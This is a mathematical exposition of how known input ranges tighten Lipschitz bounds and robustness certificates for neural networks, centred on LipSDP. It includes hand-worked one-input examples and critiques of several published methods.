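# Using known input ranges to tighten Lipschitz bounds for neural networks

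## Lipschitz bounds, robustness certificates and the input set

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor by which the function can magnify a change in its input. For a neural network, it measures sensitivity. If the constant is 5, shifting any input by a distance of 0.1 in any direction shifts the output by at most 0.5. This matters for classifiers because of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to change the network's decision. A small Lipschitz constant rules out such changes for alterations up to a definite size. Control engineers who put a network inside a feedback loop use the constant as a limit on the controller's gain when proving that the loop is stable.

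Computing the exact Lipschitz constant is infeasible for networks of ordinary size, so people use a Lipschitz bound, which is a proven upper limit on the constant. Most methods compute this bound as if the input could be any list of numbers, but real inputs have narrower ranges. For example, a pixel's brightness lies between 0 and 1, and the water level in a tank lies between the floor and the rim. Restricting the calculation to the input set, meaning the inputs that can occur, often gives a smaller bound. This can happen because the network is less sensitive on those inputs, or because the calculation overestimates the constant by less even though the network is just as sensitive.

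In symbols, write ‖·‖ for the ordinary Euclidean length of a vector, also called the ℓ2 norm. The (global) Lipschitz constant of a network f is the smallest L for which

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L ‖x − y‖ for all inputs x and y.

### From an output margin to a certified radius

A classifier gives every class a score and picks the class with the highest one. Number the winning class 1, and let the margin m(x) be the winning score f₁(x) minus the best of the other scores. A perturbation δ can change the decision only if some rival class j catches up, which means that the difference f₁ − fⱼ must fall from at least m(x) to zero. This difference is the inner product of the score vector with a fixed vector that has a 1 in the first place, a −1 in place j and zeros elsewhere. The fixed vector has length √2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, then, the difference changes by at most √2 times the distance that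 the score vector moves, and the score vector moves by at most L‖δ‖. No rival can catch up while √2 L‖δ‖ stays below m(x), and the certified radius is

r = m(x) / (√2 L).

*Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019) derives the same formula geometrically, with m(x)/√2 as the distance from the score vector to the nearest point where the top class and another class have equal scores.

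Suppose a network gives three classes the scores 4.0, 1.2 and 0.5, so the margin is 2.8. With a proven bound of L = 10, the radius is 2.8/(10√2), or about 0.198, and no perturbation shorter than that can change the decision. Proving L = 5 for the same network would double the radius to 0.396. The radius is a Euclidean length over the whole input. A 28 by 28 pixel image has 784 inputs, and a change of size t in every pixel has length 28t, so a radius of 0.198 allows a uniform change of only about 0.007 per pixel.

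The factor √2 also reflects a worst case, in which the winning score falls and the rival's score rises at the greatest joint rate that L permits. Bounding the Lipschitz constant of each difference f₁ − fⱼ directly avoids this factor but requires one calculation per rival.

A certificate of this kind shows that a decision is stable, not that it is correct. If the network is confidently wrong at x, the certificate guarantees that it stays wrong throughout the neighbourhood, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking*. They also warn that a good bound does not by itself make certificates useful, because ordinary training does not push the decision boundary away from the data. In the formula, a smaller L enlarges the certified neighbourhood in proportion to the margin, so a tiny margin still gives a small neighbourhood.

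### Restricting the inputs to a set X

The local Lipschitz constant over an input set X, written L(X), is the smallest number for which the defining inequality holds for all x and y in X. It cannot exceed the global constant, because it is a maximum over fewer pairs.

L(X) can also be expressed through derivatives. The Jacobian J(x) is the matrix of partial derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs, and its norm (its largest singular value) is the greatest magnification of a very small step away from x. When X is convex and has an interior, L(X) equals the largest Jacobian norm in X. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026), a survey of the field, presents this equality and its extension to functions with kinks. L(X) is at least the largest Jacobian norm because small steps inside X achieve magnifications arbitrarily close to the norm at each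 point. The proof that L(X) is no larger uses convexity, which ensures that the straight segment between any two points x and y in X stays in X. The change in f between y and x is the sum of the small changes along this segment. Each is at most the local Jacobian norm times the length of the step, so the total is at most the largest Jacobian norm in X times ‖x − y‖.

If X has a gap, the local Lipschitz constant can exceed the largest absolute derivative on X. An example is the one-input network f(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x − 1) − 1, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. This f equals −1 up to x = −1, rises with slope 1 until x = 1, and equals 1 from there on. Suppose X contains the numbers from −3 to −2 and from 2 to 3. The derivative is zero at every point of X because f changes only inside the gap, yet f(2) − f(−2) = 2 over a distance of 4, so the local constant is 0.5. The boxes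 and balls people use in practice are convex and have no gaps. For a nonconvex set, one can use its convex hull and accept a somewhat larger value.

A certificate from a local Lipschitz bound holds only when the original input and the perturbed input both lie in X. Suppose the same function f classifies inputs by its sign, and X is the interval from 2 to 3. Since f is constant on X, L(X) = 0, and the margin formula at x = 2.5 gives an infinite radius if this condition is ignored. But f has the opposite sign at x = −1. The value L(X) = 0 is correct, but it doesn't limit how much f changes outside X.

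How restrictive it is to require that perturbed inputs stay in X depends on what X represents. If X is a ball of radius R around one data point, the certified radius is the smaller of R and m(x)/(√2 L(X)). In the three-class example, if L(X) ≤ 5 over a ball of radius 0.3, the margin formula gives 0.396, but the certified radius is only 0.3. Enlarging the ball raises this cap but usually also raises the Lipschitz bound, so finding the largest certified radius requires a search over R. If X is instead a box of physical ranges, perturbations that respect the ranges never leave X, so the requirement adds no further restriction. The certificate does not cover inputs outside those ranges, which could come from a faulty sensor or an attacker who can write arbitrary numbers into the input.

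### Why people settle for bounds

For a network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, the Jacobian at x is W₁DW₀, where W₀ and W₁ are the weight matrices and D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each neuron that is on at x and a 0 for each that is off. The Lipschitz constant is the largest norm of this Jacobian over all the on/off patterns that some input produces. With 100 hidden neurons, there are 2¹⁰⁰ patterns to consider, more than 10³⁰. Luo and colleagues cite a proof by Virmaux and Scaman that finding the constant is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm is known that works for all networks. They also cite a result of Jordan and Dimakis that even a good approximation is intractable under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP.

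These worst-case results matter less for small input sets. Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, note that one can compute the local constant to any accuracy in polynomial time if the radius is small enough. For ReLU networks, this is because no neuron switches inside a small enough ball around a typical point, which leaves a single pattern D.

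The easiest bound to compute is the product of the layers' norms. A linear layer with weight matrix W magnifies distances by at most ‖W‖, its largest singular value, and ReLU magnifies them by at most 1, so L ≤ ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₀‖ for one hidden layer, and similarly for more. This bound is valid but often very loose. It is exact only if the direction each layer stretches most comes out aligned with the direction the next layer stretches most, at an input where the activations in between pass the signal at full strength. Under the artificial assumption that the relevant singular vectors are random and independent, Virmaux and Scaman's refinement of the product is smaller by a factor of about π for each pair of adjacent layers, or about 97 for a five-layer network.

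Kuang and colleagues trace the looseness of the product bound to several causes. The simplest is dead neurons. If y = ReLU(1000x) is fed into ReLU(−1000y), the output is always zero, but the product bound is a million. Biases, the constants that a layer adds before the activation, also matter because they determine where along the input each neuron is steep. The slopes add up only where the steep stretches overlap. Kuang and colleagues construct networks with d hidden neurons whose product bound grows in proportion to d, while changing only the biases moves the true constant anywhere from zero to the same order. Another cause is how the weights are scaled. Dividing a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and multiplying its outgoing weights by the same number doesn't change the network's function, but it can make the product of norms arbitrarily large.

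One of their small experiments shows how much such things matter in a trained network. For a three-layer ReLU network trained on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, the product bound was 26.78. Choosing the best rescaling of the neurons lowered it to 21.94 in 31 seconds. ECLipsE, a layer-by-layer method built on the semidefinite programming described below, reached 17.88 in just under five minutes. All three numbers bound the same function on the same inputs, so the total drop of 8.90 comes from a tighter calculation, and rescaling alone accounts for more than half of it.

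Relaxation slack is the name for this waste, the gap between a computed bound and the true constant on the same input set. If B is a bound over all inputs and B(X) a bound over X, the gain from knowing X splits into two parts:

B − B(X) = (L − L(X)) + (slack over all inputs − slack over X).

The term L − L(X) is a real fall in sensitivity, and the rest is a change in slack. In the MNIST experiment, L − L(X) is zero by construction because X never changed. With a smaller input set, both terms can contribute, and the two bounds alone are not enough to determine how much each contributes. That requires L and L(X) themselves, or at least good lower bounds on them.

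A range of methods lies between the crude product bound and the intractable exact constant. In the comparison by Luo and colleagues, methods that sample gradients scale well and often come close, but they guarantee nothing because the samples may miss the steepest point. Integer programming gives exact constants for ReLU networks on bounded sets, but is limited to small networks. Convex relaxations such as LipSDP need an intermediate amount of computation and give guaranteed upper bounds. Brau and colleagues report that over the past decade the field has largely turned to building networks from layers whose Lipschitz constant is 1 by design, so that L doesn't need to be estimated. Kuang and colleagues instead train networks with sine and cosine activations, for which the product bound is less loose. Neither of these approaches helps someone who wants to know how sensitive an ordinary, already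 trained network is. LipSDP remains the natural starting point for that task, and it can easily incorporate input ranges.

### LipSDP for one hidden layer

Fazlyab and colleagues introduced LipSDP, a semidefinite program (SDP), in 2019. An SDP is a convex optimisation problem that constrains a matrix, linear in the unknowns, to have no positive eigenvalues. Solvers reliably find the global optimum of such problems.

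A network with one hidden layer computes f(x) = W₁φ(W₀x + b₀) + b₁, where b₀ and b₁ are the biases and φ applies the activation function to each entry of its argument. If two inputs x and y differ by Δx = x − y, the inputs to the hidden neurons, called pre-activations, differ by Δu = W₀Δx, because the bias b₀ cancels. After the activation the difference is a vector Δa, and the network's outputs differ by W₁Δa. Every step is linear except the one from Δu to Δa.

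For that step LipSDP uses a single fact about each neuron, called slope restriction. The slope of the line through any two points on the graph of the activation function lies between two numbers α and β:

α ≤ (φ(u) − φ(v)) / (u − v) ≤ β.

For ReLU and tanh, the tightest values over all inputs are α = 0 and β = 1. For the sigmoid, they are α = 0 and β = 1/4, as Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020) note in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*. The 2019 paper lists β = 1 for the sigmoid, which is valid but loose. With α = 0, the LipSDP bound for one hidden layer is proportional to β, so using 1 instead of 1/4 makes the bound four times larger.

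For one neuron, slope restriction means that Δa − αΔu and Δa − βΔu never have the same sign, so their product is at most zero. Multiplying out, and then multiplying by −2 to match the usual form, gives a quadratic inequality:

−2αβ Δu² + 2(α + β) Δu Δa − 2 Δa² ≥ 0.

Each hidden neuron has one such inequality. Multiply the one for neuron i by a number λᵢ ≥ 0, its multiplier, and add them all up. With T the diagonal matrix of the multipliers and Δu = W₀Δx, the sum is

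S = −2αβ ΔxᵀW₀ᵀTW₀Δx + 2(α + β) ΔxᵀW₀ᵀTΔa − 2 ΔaᵀTΔa ≥ 0.

This holds for every pair of inputs, whatever multipliers one chooses. (The 2019 paper also allowed multipliers that couple different neurons, a variant that Pauli and colleagues disproved by counterexample; the diagonal form given here is sound.)

The aim is to show that ‖W₁Δa‖² ≤ ρ‖Δx‖² for some number ρ, because √ρ is then a Lipschitz bound. It is enough to find multipliers for which

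‖W₁Δa‖² − ρ‖Δx‖² + S ≤ 0 for all vectors Δx and Δa.

Since S is never negative for differences that come from the network, the remaining terms on the left must then be at most zero, and this is the claim. The left-hand side is a quadratic form in Δx and Δa together, and a quadratic form is at most zero everywhere exactly when its matrix has no positive eigenvalues. In matrix notation, with "⪯ 0" for that property and I for the identity matrix, the condition reads:

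```
M(ρ, T)  =  ⎡ −2αβ W₀ᵀTW₀ − ρI      (α + β) W₀ᵀT  ⎤
            ⎣ (α + β) TW₀           −2T + W₁ᵀW₁   ⎦   ⪯  0
```

The unknowns are ρ and the multipliers on the diagonal of T, and M is linear in them. LipSDP minimises ρ = L² subject to M(ρ, T) ⪯ 0 and λᵢ ≥ 0, and the bound is the square root of the minimum. Networks with more hidden layers use the same construction with a larger matrix, and the differences of all the layers are stacked in one vector. Solving time rises steeply with width. In the 2019 timings, a network with a single hidden layer of 500 neurons took about 5 seconds, and one with 3,000 neurons took about 12 minutes.

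A function that Kuang and colleagues use to explain slope restriction is small enough to carry through by hand: f(x) = φ(3x) − φ(x), with one input and two hidden neurons. If all one knew was that slopes lie between −1 and 1, the two terms could reinforce each other and the best bound would be 3 + 1 = 4. With slopes between 0 and 1 it is 3, which occurs when the first neuron has slope 1 and the second slope 0. The product of layer norms is √10 · √2, or about 4.47. LipSDP finds the 3. Set λ₁ = 1, λ₂ = 3 and ρ = 9, and the quadratic form becomes

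−(3Δx − Δa₁ − Δa₂)² − 4Δa₂²,

which is visibly never positive, so √9 = 3 is a valid bound.

Whether 3 is the true Lipschitz constant depends on the biases, which the calculation does not use. With ReLU for φ and no biases, both neurons switch on at x = 0, so the function is 2·ReLU(x) and its constant is 2, a third below the bound. If the second neuron instead has a bias of −5, then f(x) = ReLU(3x) − ReLU(x − 5). Only the first neuron is on between 0 and 5, so the slope there is 3 and the bound is exact. LipSDP gives 3 for both networks because b₀ cancels when the derivation takes differences, so its bound must hold for any biases.

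For the same reason, the 2019 paper's evidence for LipSDP's accuracy calls for caution. Fazlyab and colleagues compare their bounds with the norm of the product of the weight matrices, ‖W₁W₀‖ for one hidden layer, and describe this norm as a lower bound on the true constant. For ReLU networks, that is guaranteed only if some input activates every neuron at once. The network ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), for example, equals x and so has constant 1, but its ‖W₁W₀‖ is 2. ‖W₁W₀‖ is a lower bound on the LipSDP bound, because LipSDP allows slopes between 0 and 1 and so always includes the case where every neuron has slope 1. A LipSDP value close to ‖W₁W₀‖ is therefore close to the smallest value the method could have given, but the true constant may be well below it.

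The input set affects M only through the slope bounds α and β, which appear as the product αβ in the upper left block and as the sum α + β in the off-diagonal blocks. The quadratic inequalities hold neuron by neuron, so each neuron can have its own slope bounds αᵢ and βᵢ. Then αβT becomes the diagonal matrix with entries αᵢβᵢλᵢ, (α + β)T becomes the diagonal matrix with entries (αᵢ + βᵢ)λᵢ, and M stays linear in the unknowns. If x and y both lie in X, neuron i receives only values from a limited range, its pre-activation interval, so αᵢ and βᵢ need to hold only between points of that interval. The rest of the proof is unchanged, and √ρ becomes a bound on L(X). The ends of the interval depend on W₀x + b₀, so the biases, which dropped out of the global calculation, now affect the bound.

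Narrower slope bounds can lower the minimum of ρ but cannot raise it. If αᵢ = βᵢ, as for a ReLU neuron that stays on throughout X, the neuron's inequality reduces to −2(Δaᵢ − αᵢΔuᵢ)² ≥ 0. This holds only if Δaᵢ = αᵢΔuᵢ, so the calculation represents the neuron exactly.

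## Four one-input networks worked by hand

When a network has a single input, calculus gives its true Lipschitz constant, both over all inputs and over a range. We can then calculate exactly how much of the tightening from a known range comes from lower sensitivity, L − L(X), and how much comes from removing slack in the bound. The four networks below have only one or two neurons each, but people apply the same bounding method to large networks.

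### From an input range to slope bounds

Suppose the input set is a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each input. Write c for the centre of the box and r for the vector of its half-widths. At the centre, the pre-activations of the first hidden layer are W₀c + b₀. Moving each input as far as its limits allow, in whichever direction raises a given neuron's pre-activation, adds the sum of the half-widths weighted by the absolute weights. The pre-activation intervals therefore run from

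W₀c + b₀ − |W₀|r to W₀c + b₀ + |W₀|r,

where |W₀| holds the absolute values of the weights. This is interval arithmetic. Hashemi, Ruths and Fazlyab (2020), in *Certifying Incremental Quadratic Constraints for Neural Networks via Convex Optimization*, use it as the first step in extending LipSDP from all inputs to a bounded set. In the first hidden layer, the interval is exact for each neuron taken alone.

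The next step turns each interval into slope bounds. By the mean value theorem, the slope of a line through two points on a smooth curve equals the curve's slope somewhere between them. So α and β can be the activation function's smallest and largest derivatives over the pre-activation interval, as Hashemi and colleagues prove.

The derivative of tanh at v is 1/cosh²(v). It equals 1 at v = 0 and falls off equally on both sides, a fact that Hamelbeck and Schiffer (2025), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation*, use to find slope bounds for recurrent networks. The rule for tanh is therefore:

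- α is the derivative at the end of the interval farther from 0.
- β is 1 if the interval contains 0, and otherwise the derivative at the end nearer to 0.

The values needed below are 0.786 at ±0.5, 0.420 at ±1, 0.071 at ±2 and 0.010 at ±3.

Forgetting the case β = 1 is an easy mistake, and it makes the result invalid. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) extends the layer-by-layer method ECLipsE to bounded input sets. It states the general rule correctly but also gives a shortcut for tanh that always sets β to the derivative at the end nearer 0. On an interval from −1 to 1, the two ends are equally far from 0, so the shortcut gives α = β = 0.42 and treats the neuron as a straight line, although its slope at 0 is 1. For tanh(2x) + tanh(x) with x between −1 and 1, the shortcut gives a "bound" of 0.56, but the true slope at x = 0 is 3. The paper's algorithm refers to the general rule,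 which doesn't have this fault.

ReLU has no derivative at 0, so Hashemi and colleagues treat it separately. If the lower end of the interval is at least 0, the neuron is always on and α = β = 1. If the upper end is at most 0, it is always off and α = β = 0. Otherwise α = 0 and β = 1, as in the global calculation. Xu and Sivaranjani list α = 0 and β = 1 for ReLU whatever the interval. These values are valid but make no use of the input range. Elsewhere they allow for ReLU neurons with α = β and remark that these are common in local calculations.

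For a second hidden layer, one applies the activation function to both ends of each pre-activation interval. Because tanh and ReLU never decrease, the results bound the neurons' outputs and form the box for the next layer. These intervals are usually too wide, because a box lets its coordinates vary independently, whereas the neurons of one layer all depend on the same input. For example, if a second-layer tanh neuron has pre-activation tanh(2x) − tanh(x) + 1 and x ranges from −0.5 to 0.5, interval arithmetic gives −0.22 to 2.22. This interval contains 0, so β = 1. The pre-activation actually stays between 0.70 and 1.30, where the slope is at most 0.63. Such errors grow with depth and box size, and Kuang and colleagues observe that propagated intervals become uninformative when the input set is large. Tighter ways to compute the intervals exist, but the four networks below don't need them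 because each has only one hidden layer.

### What LipSDP computes for a single input

Consider a network with one input, one output and one hidden layer,

f(x) = c₁φ(w₁x + b₁) + … + cₙφ(wₙx + bₙ),

and call gᵢ = cᵢwᵢ the gain of the path through neuron i. For any two inputs, the slope of the line between the corresponding points on the graph of f is g₁s₁ + … + gₙsₙ, where sᵢ is the slope of neuron i's activation between its two pre-activations. LipSDP uses only the fact that sᵢ lies between αᵢ and βᵢ. It therefore has to allow every combination of such slopes, including combinations that no pair of inputs produces. Its bound cannot be smaller than

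B = the largest value of |g₁s₁ + … + gₙsₙ| when each sᵢ ranges freely between αᵢ and βᵢ.

For this simple kind of network, LipSDP attains exactly this value. To see why, let mᵢ be the midpoint of neuron i's slope range and hᵢ half its width, and write sᵢ = mᵢ + hᵢzᵢ. With k = |Σgᵢmᵢ|, the largest value is B = k + Σ|gᵢ|hᵢ. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

(Σgᵢsᵢ)² ≤ B(k + Σ|gᵢ|hᵢzᵢ²) = B² − B Σ|gᵢ|hᵢ(1 − zᵢ²),

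and the last term, BΣ|gᵢ|hᵢ(1 − zᵢ²), is the sum S of LipSDP's quadratic inequalities for Δx = 1, with the multipliers

λᵢ = B|cᵢ| / (|wᵢ|(βᵢ − αᵢ)).

These multipliers prove the bound B. For φ(3x) − φ(x), where φ has slopes between 0 and 1, the formula gives λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 3, the same values that proved the bound of 3 for this function in the earlier example.

So we can work out the four networks without a solver, by finding the slope ranges and picking the combination that gives the steepest total slope.

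### The four networks

In the table, B is the LipSDP bound over all inputs, and B(X) is the LipSDP bound over the stated range. L and L(X) are the corresponding true Lipschitz constants.

| Network | Range of x | B | B(X) | L | L(X) | Fall in sensitivity | Slack removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tanh(2x) + tanh(x) | −1 to 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| tanh(x + 2) | −1 to 1 | 1 | 0.42 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0 |
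| tanh(2x) − tanh(x) | −0.5 to 0.5 | 2 | 1.21 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.79 |
| ReLU(x + 2) + ReLU(x − 2) | −1 to 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The two paths of tanh(2x) + tanh(x) have gains 2 and 1. Each tanh has a maximum slope of 1, so the bound over all inputs is 2 + 1 = 3. If x is between −1 and 1, the pre-activation intervals are [−2, 2] and [−1, 1]. Both contain 0, so both maximum slopes β are still 1 and the bound is still 3. No method can lower it, because the function's derivative at x = 0 is 3. The same is true of any range around 0. If x is between 0.5 and 1, the maximum slopes are β = 0.420 and β = 0.786, and the bound drops to 2 × 0.420 + 0.786 = 1.63, which is the true Lipschitz constant on that range.

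This case matters in practice because people often normalise a network's inputs to a fixed range, which is the reason Hamelbeck and Schiffer give for trying local slope bounds. But if the range is centred on 0 and the biases are small, the steepest point of many first-layer tanh neurons still lies inside the interval.

The bias in tanh(x + 2) moves its steepest point to x = −2, outside the input range from −1 to 1. The pre-activation runs from 1 to 3, so β = 0.42, and the bound falls from its global value of 1 to 0.42. The true Lipschitz constant on this range is also 0.42, the function's slope at x = −1.

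For tanh(2x) − tanh(x), the gains are 2 and −1, so the two paths partly cancel. The derivative has its maximum of 1 at x = 0 and never goes below about −0.28, so the true constant is 1, both on the whole line and on every range around 0. The global bound is 2 because LipSDP allows the first tanh to have slope 1 while the second has slope 0, which would require x to be near 0 and far from 0 at once. With x between −0.5 and 0.5, the slope of the second tanh is at least 0.786, so the bound falls to 2 × 1 − 0.786 = 1.21.

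All of this gain comes from removing slack in the bound. The network is no less steep on this range than elsewhere, since its steepest point is in the middle of the range. The tighter bound still enlarges the certified radius by about 65% for perturbations that stay within the range.

The remaining slack of 0.21 again arises because the calculation combines the slope of tanh(2x) at x = 0 with the slope of tanh(x) at x = ±0.5. Splitting the range into three pieces reduces the slack further. The bound is 1.06 from −0.25 to 0.25 and 0.79 on each of the two outer pieces. The largest derivative over the whole range is the largest over any piece, so 1.06 is a valid bound for all x between −0.5 and 0.5. This takes three calculations instead of one, and the number of pieces grows quickly when a network has many inputs.

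ReLU(x + 2) + ReLU(x − 2) has slope 2 when x exceeds 2, because both neurons are then on. When x is between −1 and 1, the pre-activation of ReLU(x + 2) runs from 1 to 3 and that of ReLU(x − 2) from −3 to −1, so the first neuron is always on, the second is always off, and the function is x + 2. Restricting x to this range therefore lowers both the bound and the true constant from 2 to 1. With ReLU, unlike tanh, these values change in jumps as the range changes. Both stay at 1 if the range widens to −2 to 2, but return to 2 if it extends past 2.

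### When lowering β or raising α helps

If all gains are positive, as with tanh(x + 2), the network is steepest when every neuron has its largest slope, so B = Σgᵢβᵢ. Lowering any βᵢ then lowers B in proportion to that path's gain, and the values of α do not affect B.

Raising α tightens the bound only where paths cancel. In tanh(2x) − tanh(x), the total slope is largest when the negative path has its smallest slope, so with a larger α that path must cancel more of the positive one. Lowering β for the negative path would not help here, because it only limits how far the total slope can fall below zero. Both values of β are still 1, so the gain comes entirely from α = 0.786.

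Knowing the input range lowers β to 0 for a ReLU neuron that is always off and raises α to 1 for one that is always on. The gain for ReLU(x + 2) + ReLU(x − 2) comes entirely from the always-off neuron. Knowing that the other neuron is always on shows that the function is linear over that range but doesn't lower the bound, because that neuron has nothing to cancel.

The fastest variant in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* replaces the SDP with a closed formula. To do so, Xu and Sivaranjani reset a positive α to 0 and keep only β. On tanh(2x) − tanh(x) with x between −0.5 and 0.5, this brings back the global slope ranges, so the variant cannot prove a bound below 2. It keeps the whole gain for tanh(x + 2), where only β matters. Trained networks have weights of both signs, so paths often cancel, and discarding α will usually loosen the bound.

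Knowing whether α or β lowered the bound is not enough to determine whether the network's sensitivity also fell. ReLU(3x) − ReLU(x) and ReLU(3x) − ReLU(x − 5) both have a global LipSDP bound of 3, but their true global constants are 2 and 3. When x lies between 6 and 7, all neurons are on, so α rises to 1 and the bound for both networks falls to 2, which is also their true constant on this range. The drop only removes slack for the first network, whose true constant was already 2, but it reflects a real fall in sensitivity for the second, whose true constant was 3.

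### Narrower slope bounds never worsen the optimum

Xu and Sivaranjani state as a theorem, for any number of layers, that narrowing the neurons' slope ranges never raises the optimal LipSDP bound.

The theorem is correct, but the proof they print holds the multipliers fixed while it narrows the slope ranges, and that step fails even for one neuron. Let f(x) = φ(x), with slopes between 0 and 1. With λ = 1 and ρ = 1, LipSDP's quadratic form is −(Δa − Δx)², which is never positive, so the bound is 1. Now suppose the slopes lie between 0.5 and 1. If λ stays at 1, the form becomes

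−Δa² + 3ΔaΔx − (1 + ρ)Δx²,

which is never positive only if ρ is at least 1.25. The certified bound would rise to about 1.12, although more is known about the neuron than before. Doubling the multiplier to λ = 2 restores the bound of 1.

The same repair works in general. When a neuron's slope range narrows, multiply λ by the old width divided by the new width. Equivalently, write λ = μ/(β − α) and keep μ fixed. For a pair of inputs with Δa = sΔu, the neuron then contributes 2μΔu² · h(s) to the sum S, where

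h(s) = (s − α)(β − s) / (β − α).

LipSDP requires that ‖W₁Δa‖² − ρ‖Δx‖² + S never be positive, so a smaller h(s) makes the requirement easier to meet. We still need to check that narrowing the range never raises h(s) for any number s.

- If s lies inside the new range, let p and q be its distances from the two ends. Then h(s) = pq/(p + q) = 1/(1/p + 1/q), which shrinks when either distance shrinks.
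- If s lies in the old range but outside the new one, h(s) goes from at least zero to below zero.
- If s lies outside the old range, at a distance y beyond the nearer end, then h(s) = −y − y²/(β − α). Narrowing the range cannot reduce y and makes the width β − α smaller, so h(s) cannot rise.

The remaining case, Δu = 0, contributes −2μΔa²/(β − α), which also falls as the width shrinks. LipSDP can therefore still prove any ρ with the new slope ranges that it could prove with the old ones, so the minimum cannot go up. A smaller input box never gives a wider interval at any step of the recipe, so shrinking the box never raises the bound.

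This guarantee applies to the optimum of the full SDP. ECLipsE-Gen-Local is faster because it chooses the multipliers one layer at a time, but it may not reach that optimum as a result. The theorem therefore does not rule out that narrower slope ranges occasionally give a looser bound.

When α and β coincide, the ratio of widths is infinite. The theorem still holds as a limit, because a large enough multiplier brings ρ arbitrarily close to its old value or below it. Xu and Sivaranjani show that the multiplier of such a neuron can grow without limit while the optimum stays the same, and they warn that solvers may return very large values alongside ordinary ones, which causes rounding problems. They solve for the other neurons first and then give this neuron a moderately large multiple of the average multiplier. If every neuron in a layer has α = β, they skip the optimisation for that layer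 and merge it with the next into a single linear map with weight matrix W₁DW₀, where D holds the slopes. For ReLU(x + 2) + ReLU(x − 2) with x between −1 and 1, the merged weight is 1, which is the exact Lipschitz constant.

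## An image classifier and random networks

The four networks worked by hand each had one input and one hidden layer. With more inputs, computing the bound generally requires a solver, and with more layers, the pre-activation intervals are no longer exact. Hashemi and colleagues addressed both complications in 2020, when they extended LipSDP to a bounded input set. They tested the extended method on random networks and on one image from MNIST.

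### Constraints that hold on a bounded set

Their building block is the local incremental quadratic constraint. It is incremental because it concerns the difference between two inputs, and local because it only has to hold for inputs from stated sets. Take a function φ, a point x from a set X and a point y from a set Y. Stack the input difference x − y and the output difference φ(x) − φ(y) into one vector d. The function satisfies the constraint with symmetric matrix Q if

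dᵀQd ≥ 0 for all x in X and y in Y.

LipSDP's inequality for a single neuron has this form, with −2αβλ and −2λ on the diagonal of Q and (α + β)λ off the diagonal. The Lipschitz property of the whole network also has this form, since L²‖x − y‖² − ‖f(x) − f(y)‖² ≥ 0 is a quadratic inequality in x − y and f(x) − f(y). As in LipSDP, one adds up the layers' constraints, subtracts the desired constraint for the whole network, and checks that the result is never positive. Other choices of the matrix for the whole network express properties such as invertibility or the stability of a feedback loop that contains the network.

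The definition lets X and Y differ, but Hashemi and colleagues work out only the case X = Y. The general case would suit robustness certificates, which compare every perturbed image with one fixed original. Suppose a ReLU neuron receives −1 at the original image and anything from −2 to 1 across the input set. The slope between two arbitrary points of that interval can be 1, so β = 1. The slope between −1 and any other point is at most 1/2, which it reaches when the input rises by 2 to 1 and the output rises from 0 to 1. Fixing one point at −1 would therefore halve β for this neuron. The result would bound only changes from the original image, not L(X), but a certificate for that image requires only such a bound.

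### Linear bounds for the pre-activation intervals

Linear bounds can preserve part of the dependence between neurons that interval arithmetic ignores. Each neuron's activation function lies between two straight lines over its pre-activation interval. Substituting these lines into the next layer's formula gives linear bounds on that layer's pre-activations.

The second-layer neuron in the earlier example has pre-activation tanh(2x) − tanh(x) + 1, with x between −0.5 and 0.5. On this range, tanh(2x) stays within 0.082 of 1.524x, and tanh(x) stays within 0.015 of 0.924x. The pre-activation therefore stays within 0.097 of 0.6x + 1, so it lies between 0.60 and 1.40. Interval arithmetic gave −0.22 to 2.22, and the true range is 0.70 to 1.30. Because the new interval excludes 0, β falls from 1 to 0.71, close to the 0.63 obtained from the true range.

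The gain depends on carrying the lines all the way back to x, where the slopes 1.524 and 0.924 partly cancel. *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes this backward substitution, which verification tools commonly use. Hashemi and colleagues adapt the same idea from a 2018 method by Huan Zhang and co-authors, but the algorithm Hashemi and colleagues print goes back only one layer. It bounds each layer's pre-activations by linear functions of the previous layer's pre-activations, then takes the largest and smallest values of those functions over the previous layer's box.

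That shortcut loses the advantage because the box lets the two pre-activations, 2x and x, vary independently, so the slopes cannot cancel. With the lines above, the one-layer version gives −0.32 to 2.32, which is wider than the range from interval arithmetic. For an activation function that never decreases, no other choice of lines would give a narrower range than interval arithmetic, which already finds the exact range of the next pre-activation over the previous box. Valid lines have to enclose that range. The paper's local bounds are still valid, but full back-substitution could well lower them.

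Xu and Sivaranjani instead compute each interval by taking a neuron's value at the centre of an input ball, then adding and subtracting the ball's radius times a Lipschitz bound for that neuron. In the example, the value at the centre is 1, the radius is 0.5 and the local LipSDP bound is 1.21, so the interval runs from 0.39 to 1.61 and β is 0.86. This result is worse than back-substitution's but better than interval arithmetic's, and the calculation reuses matrices that their layer-by-layer method has already computed.

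### Random networks

In their first experiment, Hashemi and colleagues drew the weights of tanh networks from a normal distribution and let each input range from −ε to ε. They computed the ratio of the local bound to the global bound for several widths and depths, with ten random networks of each size. The ratio rose towards 1 as ε grew.

How soon it gets there should depend on the network's size. A standard normal weight has an average absolute value of about 0.8, so the formula for the first layer's intervals gives a typical half-width of 0.8nε for n inputs. With 20 inputs and ε = 0.1, the half-width is 1.6, and the slope of tanh at 1.6 is only 0.15. If the biases are zero, every interval contains 0, so β stays at 1 and the known range can help only by raising α. Each further layer widens the intervals until the tanh outputs approach their limits of ±1. Wide and deep random networks should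 therefore lose the benefit of a known range at smaller values of ε than narrow, shallow ones.

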